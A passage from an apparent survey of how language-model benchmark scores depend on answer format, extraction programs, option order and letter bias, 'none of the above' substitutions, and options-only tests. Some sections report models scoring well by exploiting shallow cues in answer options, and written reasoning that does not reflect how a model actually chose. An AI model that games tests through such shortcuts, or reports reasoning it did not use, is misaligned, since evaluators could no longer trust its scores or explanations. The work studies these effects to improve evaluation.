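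Formatting does not explain every gain from training without correct answers. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) compared rewarding models for confidence with rewarding them for format. The confidence reward usually produced better results, though on some tests it was no better or slightly worse.

Researchers still disagree about why uninformative rewards work and for which models. One explanation is that Qwen had seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that uninformative rewards, including format-only ones, lead Qwen models to retrieve memorised answers.

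Memorised problems cannot fully explain the gains from random rewards. Chen, Li and colleagues (*Exploration vs Exploitation*, 2025) also found gains in Llama models, although they cite another group whose random rewards did not reliably help. Mao, Yu and colleagues (*Probe with Participation Trophies*, 2026) found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They also followed OLMo-2 through its training and saw large gains in some runs, but only once the model had begun mid-training, a late stage of pretraining with more task-focused data.

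Mao and colleagues also trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on questions made of random tokens. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer after four hash signs, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random, accuracy never exceeded 23%. The large improvement therefore required the instruction, but not meaningful problems or information about which answers were right. The 68.5% figure comes from the best of 32 runs, so it doesn't show how much such training usually helps. Part of the improvement may also come from the model following the specified answer format more often.

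Poor formatting can also make a starting model look weaker than it is. In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with scores from official releases or standardised tests. They found that most of the papers reported much lower starting scores. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the original model did when properly tested. They list answer format, how answers were read, and settings such as the length limit among the likely causes.

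### Separating better answers from readable ones

Researchers can measure the two kinds of gain by scoring the same responses with a strict program that requires the requested format and a lenient one that also accepts answers written elsewhere. Chang and colleagues did this on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, before and after reinforcement learning. Their strict program looked for a number after four hash signs. The lenient one also looked there first, but used the last number in the response if it found none.

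| Model and prompt | Strict score before | Strict score after | Gain from format | Gain in lenient score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, default prompt | 11.1% | 75.4% | 59.7 points | 4.6 points |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, reworded prompt | 54.4% | 74.5% | 16.1 points | 3.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B, default prompt | 77.7% | 91.6% | 14.1 points | −0.2 points |
| OLMo-2 7B, default prompt | 65.6% | 85.4% | 15.8 points | 4.1 points |

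Most of the improvement came from format, and for the smallest model, rewording the prompt produced much of the improvement without any training. The last number in a response is not always the model's final answer, so the researchers also had people judge some of the responses. In all three settings they checked, the strict score rose by more than the number of correct answers did.

The habit could also override a later request for a different format. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B put its answer after the hash signs 95.45% of the time when asked. After training with boxed answers, this share fell by 35 to 74 percentage points in four of five runs, almost always because the model used a box instead, and rose slightly in the fifth. T0++ similarly kept to a trained routine when it judged entailment under a misleading question.

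Longer training can add skill beyond learning the answer format. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics. Brief training raised the share of responses in the required format from 9.2% to 53.3% and strict accuracy from 5.0% to 17.5%, while lenient accuracy changed much less. Another 2,000 steps raised lenient accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. Kung and Peng's results followed the same order. Their models gave valid answers after training on one item per task, but chose better answers only after training on many more.

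Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, tried to remove the advantage of familiarity by training every model on the test format before comparing them. They trained each model on one problem with its answer, then on the test questions without answers, rewarding it for giving its own most common answer. Models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B had led the base model by 27 points on average, and this lead almost vanished. Models trained on a stronger model's solutions kept an advantage. The extra training may have improved the base model's reasoning as well as its formatting, so although the model nearly caught up with only one answer provided, the result doesn't show that format accounted for all 27 points.

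How answers are extracted also matters in multiple-choice tests, where a model trained on mathematics may seem to have improved at unrelated subjects. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, gives an example from a science test. The original model ends its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", and the trained model puts B in a box. Both are right, but a program that reads only boxes credits only the second. On the same responses to 500 questions from this test, the measured gain was 30.6 points with such a program, 9.8 points with one that also read answers stated in the text, and 1.0 point with one that accepted more kinds of wording.

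Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice tests, programs taken from public code measured an average gain of 22.5 points. Lyu's own program measured 4.0, so 82% of the 22.5 points came from format. When language models read the responses instead, the share was 77%. Lyu generated these responses with new prompts and applied some of the programs to tests their developers had not used them for, so the percentages do not apply directly to published results.

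They also do not apply to all models. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with a different method, only about 2% of the reported gain came from format. The original model already put nearly every answer in a box when asked, and the trained one seldom used a box unless asked. Lyu compared only one pair of models of this size, and so could not tell whether the difference was due to scale, the training method or the original model.

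## Changing the letters, order and set of multiple-choice options

Researchers can change how a lettered multiple-choice question is presented without changing the wording of the question or its options. In the lettered form of the Iraq item, "Yes" is option A and "No" is option B, so the right answer is "B". If the two options swap places, the right answer becomes "A". A model that goes by content will choose "No" in either order. A model with a position bias favours a place in the list, such as the first or last, while a model with a token bias favours a letter, such as "A", wherever it appears. Researchers often call both "selection bias".

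### The size of the bias in recent models

Selection bias is mostly smaller in recent models than in models from 2023, and it nearly disappears when a model reasons at length before answering. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave eight models four versions of the MMLU exam. The correct answer was always A in one version, always B in another, and likewise for C and D. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each model's scores on its best and worst versions, with any reasoning mode switched off.

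| Model | Direct answer, no examples | Direct answer, five examples | Told to think step by step, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have much less bias. For direct answers, their figures support this only when comparing the smallest model with the rest. DeepSeek-V4 has about 200 times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B, yet its gap without examples was larger. Thinking step by step reduced bias more reliably than increasing model size did. Worked examples sometimes made the bias worse, perhaps because their correct answers were spread unevenly across the letters.

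The bias was often larger in other languages, even with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese, compared with 4 to 6 points in Arabic, Japanese and Spanish. DeepSeek-V4's gap was below 4 points in all of these languages. DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning mode on did almost equally well wherever the correct answer appeared.

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, found much the same with eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. Shuffling the options changed the accuracy of the six strongest models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, by at most 0.3 points. This is a weaker test than moving every correct answer to one letter, because a model that favours A gains on some shuffled questions and loses on others. GPT-5 also got only about a dozen questions wrong, so few of its answers could have revealed a bias. The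 better evidence against a letter bias is that no model chose any one letter significantly more often than the other letters.

In the same study, two small models with 7 and 8 billion parameters switched between right and wrong answers on 25% to 30% of the questions after shuffling. Ku attributes this to randomness because gains and losses were about equal, but a letter bias could produce the same balance. There is a stronger reason to suspect randomness: even with the order unchanged, the 7-billion-parameter model gave the same answer in all five attempts on only 35% of the questions.

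Reasoning seems to help less when models write the questions themselves. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) reports that models put the correct answers to their own questions in some positions much more often than in others, and that reasoning versions do this only slightly less.

### Telling letters from positions

Models from 2023 had much larger biases. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) studied 20 models and also moved every correct answer on MMLU to one letter. The table gives accuracy when the prompts had no worked examples.

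| Model | Original order | All A | All B | All C | All D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.0% | 61.5% | 68.6% | 64.1% | 62.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |

Llama 30B was 14 points behind GPT-3.5 in the original order but 3 points ahead when the correct answer was always A. The favoured letter varied between models, even within families trained on the same data, so letter frequency in the training data cannot fully explain the preference. *SCOPE* (2025) also found differences between models. ChatGPT and Llama models tended to choose the first of four options, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the last. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) found that some models avoided D.

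None of these results can separate a preference for a letter from a preference for a position, because A is always first and D always last. *PageRecall* (2026) describes the same problem in a question-answering system that chose D for 22 of 50 questions. Its developers traced the preference to the answering step rather than the search for sources, but did not test whether the letter or the position caused it. They had the system answer each question with the options in three orders and took the majority answer, which corrected two answers in a small trial and made none worse.

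Zheng and colleagues tried to separate GPT-3.5's bias toward certain letters from its bias toward certain positions. They calculated its accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer was A, B, C or D, and measured bias as the standard deviation of the four figures, which was 5.5 points on MMLU. They then shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C. If the bias came only from position, this should have evened out accuracy across the four letters, but the standard deviation hardly changed, at 5.1. When they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option, the standard deviation fell to 1.0.

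The researchers concluded that token bias was the main cause and that position bias was weaker and less regular. But removing the letters also changed how the models answered. GPT-3.5 had to write a whole option instead of one letter, and for the open models they compared the probabilities of the full option texts. Some of the improvement may come from this change in scoring. Several models, including Llama 30B and Falcon 40B, kept a pronounced bias without letters, and in Llama 2 70B it grew slightly on two of the three benchmarks.

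Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, dispute part of this evidence. They moved each option together with its letter and found that the effect on bias varied too widely across models to rule out position bias. They then replaced the letters with rare symbols that have no natural order. Models still favoured some symbols over others, and shuffling either the symbols or the texts changed the bias unpredictably. Models therefore seem to be biased by both symbol and position, but the researchers could not measure the relative size of the two biases. It is also not known which of them has shrunk since, because Li and colleagues moved letter and position together.

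Simple prompts did little to reduce GPT-3.5's bias. Telling the model that the options were in random order raised the bias measure from 5.5 to 6.1, and having it think step by step lowered the measure only to 4.5.

### Estimating and removing the bias

An evaluator can keep the letters, estimate how much a model favours each one, and correct for it. Zheng and colleagues' method for this, PriDe, assumes that the probability of a letter is proportional to the model's prior preference for that letter multiplied by the probability it assigns to the text beside that letter being correct.

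The evaluator presents a question several times, moving the texts so that each one appears once beside each letter. Let $p_k(d)$ be the probability of letter *d* when the texts are in the *k*th of *m* orders. The estimated prior is

$$\text{prior}(d) = \frac{g(d)}{\sum_{d'} g(d')}, \qquad g(d) = \big(p_1(d) \times p_2(d) \times \cdots \times p_m(d)\big)^{1/m}$$

Here $g(d)$ is the geometric mean of the letter's probabilities over the orders, and the division makes the letters' priors add up to one. Each letter is paired with every text across the orders, so the influence of the texts cancels out.

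Suppose the question is which planet is the largest. The probabilities below are invented and rounded.

| Order of the options | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn, Mars, Venus, Jupiter | 0.533 | 0.133 | 0.067 | 0.267 |
| Mars, Venus, Jupiter, Saturn | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| Venus, Jupiter, Saturn, Mars | 0.267 | 0.533 | 0.133 | 0.067 |
| Jupiter, Saturn, Mars, Venus | 0.727 | 0.182 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
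| Estimated prior | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

In the first order the model chooses A, Saturn. To correct this, the evaluator divides each letter's probability by its prior:

$$\text{corrected}(o) \propto \frac{p(d)}{\text{prior}(d)}$$

where *o* is the text beside letter *d* in the order shown and $p(d)$ is that letter's probability. This gives 0.533/0.500 ≈ 1.07 for Saturn, 0.53 each for Mars and Venus, and 0.267/0.125 ≈ 2.13 for Jupiter. Rescaled to add up to one, the figures are 0.25, 0.125, 0.125 and 0.5, so the answer changes to Jupiter.

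Running every question in four orders would take four times the compute, and running all 24 orders would take far more. PriDe therefore estimates the prior on a small sample, such as 5% of the questions, and applies the average to the rest. It gets its baseline from real questions, whereas contextual calibration uses a dummy input. PriDe's prior combines letter bias with position bias because A always labels the first option. The method can therefore remove both biases, but it doesn't show how much each contributed.

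PriDe reduced the bias in the 20 models and usually raised accuracy a little. It mostly changed low-confidence answers, typically to the model's second choice. A prior estimated on one subject also worked on others, though accuracy could fall slightly when the subjects were very different.

### Effects on scores and rankings

A letter bias can distort comparisons between models as well as single scores. Alzahrani and colleagues tested eleven models with up to 70 billion parameters on MMLU. With the answer choices in their original order, Llama 2 7B came last with 41.8%. When every correct answer was at A, it scored 66.4% and came first, slightly ahead of Yi-34B, the original leader. Based on the accuracies they list, 15 of the 55 pairs of models swapped ranks when every correct answer was at A, compared with four when every correct answer was at D.

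These are extreme cases, because no real exam has all its answers at A. In a more realistic test, the researchers shuffled the options in three MMLU subjects, after rewording options such as "Both A and B" that depend on the order. Yi-6B fell from third place to ninth, and Llama 2 13B Chat rose from ninth to fifth. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because the three subjects have only about 100 questions each and most of the models scored below 42% on them.

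Scores change more when the tester deliberately chooses the least favourable order. In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) tested GPT-4 and InstructGPT on five benchmarks. According to a summary by Alzahrani and colleagues, particular orders raised or lowered GPT-4's performance on some MMLU subjects by up to 30%. This is a maximum and does not estimate how much a score would change in an ordinary test.

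*Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues, 2024) reported that all ten models it tested did worse after shuffling, with drops from 6% to 27%. However, its measure counts a question only if the model answers it correctly in both the original order and a shuffled one, rather than comparing ordinary accuracy in the two orders. The resulting score can never be higher than the original accuracy, and lucky guesses alone will lower it.

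A short calculation shows how much guessing could explain. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses independently each time on the rest. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad \text{right in both orders} = k + \frac{1-k}{16}$$

Llama 3 70B Instruct scored 80.3% in the original order, which gives a *k* of about 74%. At that *k*, it should be right in both orders 75.4% of the time, and the actual figure was 75.3%. The predicted and actual figures were 39.6% and 38.0% for Gemma 7B Instruct, and 43.4% and 39.8% for Falcon 40B Instruct. Guessing on unknown questions can therefore account for most of the reported drops, leaving only the remainder to be explained by selection bias.

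The drops were largest on problem-solving subjects such as high school mathematics. One reason may be that shuffling destroys a helpful order, such as numbers listed from smallest to largest. Gupta and colleagues found that over 95% of MMLU's questions had their options in a logical order. Guidelines for human exams recommend logical ordering because a random order can make questions harder for weaker students.

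Other layout details also affect accuracy. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the letters with symbols such as "$" and "&", every model's accuracy fell, and most showed more bias. In *ICL Markup*, Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2023) had Flan-T5 models assign news headlines to lettered categories. Changing the punctuation after words such as "Headline" from a colon to a bracket changed accuracy by as much as 24 points, and whether it rose or fell depended on model size. By contrast, Alzahrani and colleagues found that leaving the subject's name out of the instructions, or ending a prompt with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:", hardly affected the rankings.

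### First letters and written answers

The bias also depends on how an evaluator scores the answer. Alzahrani and colleagues compared three methods and found that scoring the letters gave the highest accuracy but also the most bias. Cloze scoring, which leaves the list of options out of the prompt, had almost no bias but low accuracy. They recommend a compromise that lists the options but scores their text, which is also how researchers scored T0 on RTE.

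Scoring a model by its most probable first letter can give a different answer from the one it would write. *Look at the Text* reports that the two disagreed in 56.8% of cases for Gemma 7B and in more than 50% for Llama 2 7B. Written answers showed less selection bias than first letters in every model except Mistral 7B, whose first letters had relatively little bias.

For Gemma and Llama 2, written answers were also more accurate than first letters, even after correction with PriDe. Part of the bias measured in these models therefore comes from the scoring method. This explanation does not apply to the 2026 results of Li and colleagues, because they had the models generate their answers.

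Researchers know less about how a model selects a letter internally. Alzahrani and colleagues could not explain the biases from the models' answers alone and expected that an explanation would require studying the networks themselves. Gao and Gao found attention heads that copy labels from worked examples. These heads might also connect an option's text with its letter, but the prompts in that study contained no lists of options.

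In Liu's experiment, the model stopped favoring the correct label only in the later layers. If the same happens with option letters, a model could identify the right option and still produce the wrong letter. Letter bias would then be a problem of expressing an answer rather than finding it, which would fit the finding that written answers are often better.

### Replacing the correct option with "none of the above"

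Another test changes the set of options. If "none of the above" replaces the correct option, it becomes the correct answer, so a model can no longer succeed by recognising an answer that goes with the question. In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) made this change to MMLU and to a set of Spanish university entrance questions that had never been public. The table gives accuracy on the English versions.

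| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, correct option replaced | Private exam, original | Private exam, correct option replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 60% | 54% |
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 92% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 85% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 87% | 53% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 78% | 30% | 75% | 41% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 72% | 14% |

On average, the models lost 57% of their accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the private exam. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-70B and o3-mini, had the smallest relative losses on MMLU.

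In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made the same change to medical exam questions from MedQA. A clinician checked every altered question, and the researchers kept the 68 for which the new option was clearly right. All six models reasoned step by step. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 83.8% and o3-mini's from 95.6% to 79.4%, while the other four models lost between 26 and 38 percentage points. Each question is worth about 1.5 points, so small differences between models mean little.

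Both groups read the drops as a sign that models match patterns or rely on memory. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasoned would do equally well on the altered questions, because the clinical reasoning is the same. But people also score lower when "none of the above" is the correct answer. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8%. In the paper's own tests of 28 models on MMLU, the average fell from 73.8% to 35.0%. The models' loss was larger, but the students answered different questions, so the two drops are not directly comparable.

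The altered questions are harder because choosing "none of the above" requires confidence that each remaining option is wrong. An ordinary multiple-choice question only requires finding the best option, and a vague sense that one treatment suits the patient better than three others may be enough. Someone with real but partial knowledge would therefore be likely to score lower on the altered questions.

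The differences between subjects support this. Tam and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 18% in college mathematics and by 66% in business ethics. In mathematics, a model can work out the answer and see that it is missing from the list, but many ethics questions require comparing the options.

The quality of the wrong options also matters. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested decision models, which choose from a list, on lists where "none of the above" was the only correct choice. When the other options were drawn at random from the rest of the dataset, the models chose it 93% to 100% of the time. With each question's own wrong options, they chose it 79% to 88% of the time on general-knowledge questions and only 7% to 37% of the time on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Because the models nearly always chose "none of the above" when the alternatives were plainly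 wrong, a general bias against the phrase cannot explain their failures on the legal cases.

Some older models did avoid the replacement option. GPT-3.5 chose it on 9% of the MMLU questions, though random guessing would have chosen it on about 25%. Difficulty alone should not push a score that far below chance. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that "none of the above" is rarely correct in the exams in the training data, so a model may learn to avoid it. The option would then be a shallow cue that lowers scores regardless of the model's knowledge of the subject.

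The exact wording also affected accuracy. In the tests by Tam and colleagues, Llama 8B was right 32.3% of the time when the option read "None of the above" and 13.4% when it read "Answer not found". But avoiding the phrase doesn't fully explain the errors, because average accuracy over the 28 models also fell, from 73.8% to 67.4%, when the phrase replaced a wrong option instead. A model that never chose the phrase would have had only three options left and should have done at least as well as before.

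Training can change how readily a model chooses "none of the above." Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on questions that included this option, using the model's own right and wrong answers. Accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when "none of the above" was correct, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was wrong. Much of the improvement therefore came from choosing the option more often. The average of the two scores still rose by about 10 points, so the model also became better at distinguishing questions where the option was correct from those where it was wrong.

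The evidence that memorised questions cause the drop is weaker. Sánchez Salido and colleagues point out that models lost more on MMLU, which they had probably seen in training, than on the private exam, but the two exams also differ in subjects and difficulty. The researchers also say that losses were larger in each exam's original language, where memorised text should be most useful, but their average losses were slightly larger in translation. On MMLU, written in English, the loss was 56.9% in English and 58.4% in Spanish. On the Spanish exam, it was 49.8% in Spanish and 50.2% in English.

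Faulty questions can also inflate the drop. One example from Tam and colleagues asks what an unborn animal is called once it has developed its basic structure. The correct answer is "a fetus", but without that option "an embryo" looks acceptable. They used GPT-4o to screen out such questions, and its judgements agreed with people's on 72.4% of a sample. Bedi and colleagues kept only 68 of their original 100 questions after the clinician's check, which suggests that purely automatic replacement can leave many questions without a clear answer. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) adds a similar check to a newer test in which the correct answer may be missing. A screening model is given the intended answer and checks whether any other candidate would also be fully correct.

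## Hiding the question or the options

The changes in the previous section kept both the question and the options. Removing one shows what the other contributes. A model that sees only the options should do no better than guessing, unless something in them points to the answer. If the options are hidden instead, the model has to produce an answer without a list to choose from or check against.

### Options without a question

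*Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) tested four models on ARC (school science), MMLU and HellaSwag (picking the most plausible continuation of a short text) with the questions removed. Each item had four options, and the prompts began with 5 to 25 worked examples in the same question-free form. A majority baseline, which always chooses the letter that is most often correct, scores at least 25% on such items. The models beat this baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Llama 2 70B had the largest lead, scoring 58.5% on HellaSwag, 33 points above the baseline.

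The researchers then looked for explanations, starting with memorisation. They restored the question but left the options blank, removed them, or replaced all four with the right answer. Only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well on these prompts. Accuracy rose above the baseline only once, and only slightly, so memorised letters are an unlikely explanation. But a model that recognised the wording of a correct answer without remembering its letter could do well with the options alone and still fail all three tests.

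Next, they showed the models one option at a time and asked whether it was true or false. A model that called the right option and one other true received half a point, because it would have to guess between them. On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower this way than when they saw all four options together, so they must have gained from comparing the options. On HellaSwag, two of the three models in this test scored higher with single options, so an ending could be recognizable as right or wrong without the others.

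The last test checked whether a model could infer the missing question by having it generate one to fit the options and then answer it. For example, given the options glass bottle, metal can, plastic bottle and apple core, Mixtral generated a question about which was most likely to be biodegradable. The original question was which would decay fastest. On ARC and MMLU, this method scored about the same as choosing directly from the options. Giving the models an unrelated question nearly always lowered their scores.

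The researchers examined 50 of Llama 2's correct choices on ARC. In 43 of them, the model had written a question that one of the options answered, and 42% of those questions meant the same as the original. When the model chose a wrong option, its question never matched the original. For the options aluminium, copper, plastic and water, it wrote a question about which was the best conductor of electricity and chose copper, but the original question was which was least likely to let electricity flow. Inferring the question can therefore explain some of the model's correct choices when the question is hidden, but not all of them.

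### Flawed options or a good guess

Two models can choose the same option for different reasons. Suppose the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. One model might choose the can because it is the only drink, exploiting a flaw in the options. Another might infer that the question is about recycling and choose the can because it is recyclable, using knowledge that the question was meant to test.

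HellaSwag has a clear flaw of this kind. People wrote its correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so the two may differ in style. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger trained T5-Large, a much smaller model, on the options alone. It scored 72.1% on HellaSwag but close to the majority baseline on ARC. The larger models' success on ARC probably depended on what they had learned in pretraining, although ARC's training set may also have been too small for T5 to pick up subtler cues.

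Reasoning models write out their thinking, which gives some evidence of how they choose. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 models on ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. All 12 models scored well above chance when shown only the answer options, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC this way. Reasoning significantly improved accuracy in at least 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the models saw the question, but in only 15 when they saw the options alone. Longer reasoning hardly helped GPT-5 Mini when it saw only the options.

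The researchers sorted 180 pieces of reasoning about ARC options by strategy. Some relied on shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements, looked for patterns or guessed the question. Shallow cues were more common in wrong answers than right ones. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the original 83% of the time if it chose the correct answer and 9% if it chose a wrong one.

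A model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer. GPT-5 could predict the models' choices from their reasoning more than 90% of the time, but this only shows that the reasoning fits the answer. Changing the supposed cue is a stronger test. On a question about a reaction that gives off heat, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "car engine" from a list that also had a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, explaining that only the engine did not belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which was also a correct answer, the model chose the glass bottle as the odd one out.

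*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for checking benchmarks. The tool flags a question as having a shortcut only if strong models find the answer from the options alone but fail to reconstruct the question. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the models answered 83% of the sampled questions from the options alone, but the tool flagged only 6%. Removing the flagged questions from all 12 benchmarks in the study did not change the ranking of ten models.

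The 6% figure probably understates the problem. The tool also found that 47% of the TruthfulQA questions appear online, so a model that seems to infer a question may be remembering it. The options can also contain a cue even if strong models don't need it. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) reports that Turner and Kurzeja reached almost 80% on TruthfulQA with a decision tree, a simple set of yes/no rules, that never used the questions and could not have inferred them.

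Training a model to find such cues shows how much the options give away. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to pick the right option without seeing the question, then tested it on new items. The last column below gives its accuracy, rescaled so that guessing is 0% and a perfect score is 100%.

| Benchmark | Guessing | Trained on options alone | Share of the way to a perfect score |
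|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| TruthfulQA, second version | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |

GoldenSwag is a selection of HellaSwag items meant to reduce this problem, yet the trained model did even better on it. MMLU-Pro was meant to be harder than MMLU and has up to ten options, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the extra wrong ones, which may have made them easier to recognise. Some of these supposedly wrong options were also correct. In an example from *BenchMarker*, the correct answer to a question about the change in an element's atomic number was "zero", and one of the other options was "does not change".

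These figures are for a model trained to exploit the options. Without that training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when shown only the options. A model that can answer without the question may also use the question when it has one. On ARC and MMLU, the 12 models in the 2025 tests did much better with the question than without it, so their normal scores cannot come from the options alone. On SuperGPQA, the gap was small for a few models when they answered without reasoning, so the options might explain most of their scores there.

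### Questions without options

Hiding the options removes these cues but makes grading harder, because a correct written answer may be worded differently from the official one. In the method that Chandak and colleagues call answer matching, a second language model receives the question, the official answer and the written answer, and checks whether the two answers mean the same thing. This model does not need to be able to solve the problem, whereas a model grading without the official answer has to determine on its own whether the response is right.

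To compare grading methods, Chandak and colleagues used Scott's π, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of answers on which two methods agree and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The table shows how closely several methods agreed with a rule-based program that checked Qwen2.5-7B's written answers to hard mathematics problems.

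| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Written answer, matched to the official one by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Written answer, matched to the official one by Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
| Written answer, judged by DeepSeek-V3 without the official one | 0.72 |
| Each option judged true or false separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Full-text scoring of the options | 0.07 |

A very small grading model given the official answer agreed with the program more closely than a model hundreds of times larger did without it. Judging each option separately gave almost the same overall accuracy as answer matching, about 50% against 52%, but the two methods often marked the model correct on different problems. Methods with similar averages can therefore disagree about what a model can do.

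The figure for ordinary multiple choice can be low even if its answer key is correct. Suppose a model can write the right answer to 50 of 100 problems. With options, it gets the same 50 right and another 30 by elimination or luck. The two tests agree on 70 problems. The average share of right answers is 65%, so $P_e$ = 0.65² + 0.35² = 0.545, and π is only about 0.34. In 85% of the disagreements in the actual test, the model chose the right option but wrote a wrong answer. The multiple-choice answers also came from a separate attempt, and even two attempts at the same written question would not always agree.

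Because natural-language answers need human graders, two of the researchers graded four models' written answers to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. They kept only questions that made sense without options and had a single right answer, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. The best grading models agreed with a human about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Multiple-choice results agreed with the human grades much less. However, the humans, like the models, graded by comparing each response with the official answer, so the agreement shows that models can make that comparison but doesn't show that the official answers are right.

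Changing the format lowered scores and altered rankings. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy fell by more than 20% across the models, and the best scored 60%. Small commercial chat models such as GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up the rankings. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 27B and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning fell considerably. Using a different model to match the answers hardly affected the rankings.

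These rankings cover a narrower range of questions than the original benchmarks, because filtering removed more than half of the questions and favoured science and mathematics over subjects such as law and history. Answer matching also does not suit tasks with many good answers, such as translation. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could gain undeserved credit by giving a vague answer or several answers at once. Written answers cost no more overall than multiple choice, even with grading included, because models wrote longer responses when they had options to consider.

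### Options before or after reasoning

If a model solves a problem before seeing the options, the options cannot influence its solution. Raman and colleagues used this idea to test 27 models on 15 benchmarks. In one condition, the models saw the question and the options together and then reasoned. In another, they saw only the question and wrote an answer. In a third, they reasoned about the question alone, then saw the options and chose a letter without further reasoning.

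Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they could reason about the options than when they wrote their answers. Part of such a gap is luck, because a model that cannot solve a problem can still guess. To allow for this, the researchers calculated a measure that can be written as

$$E = A_{MC} - \left(A_{FT} + \frac{1 - A_{FT}}{k}\right)$$

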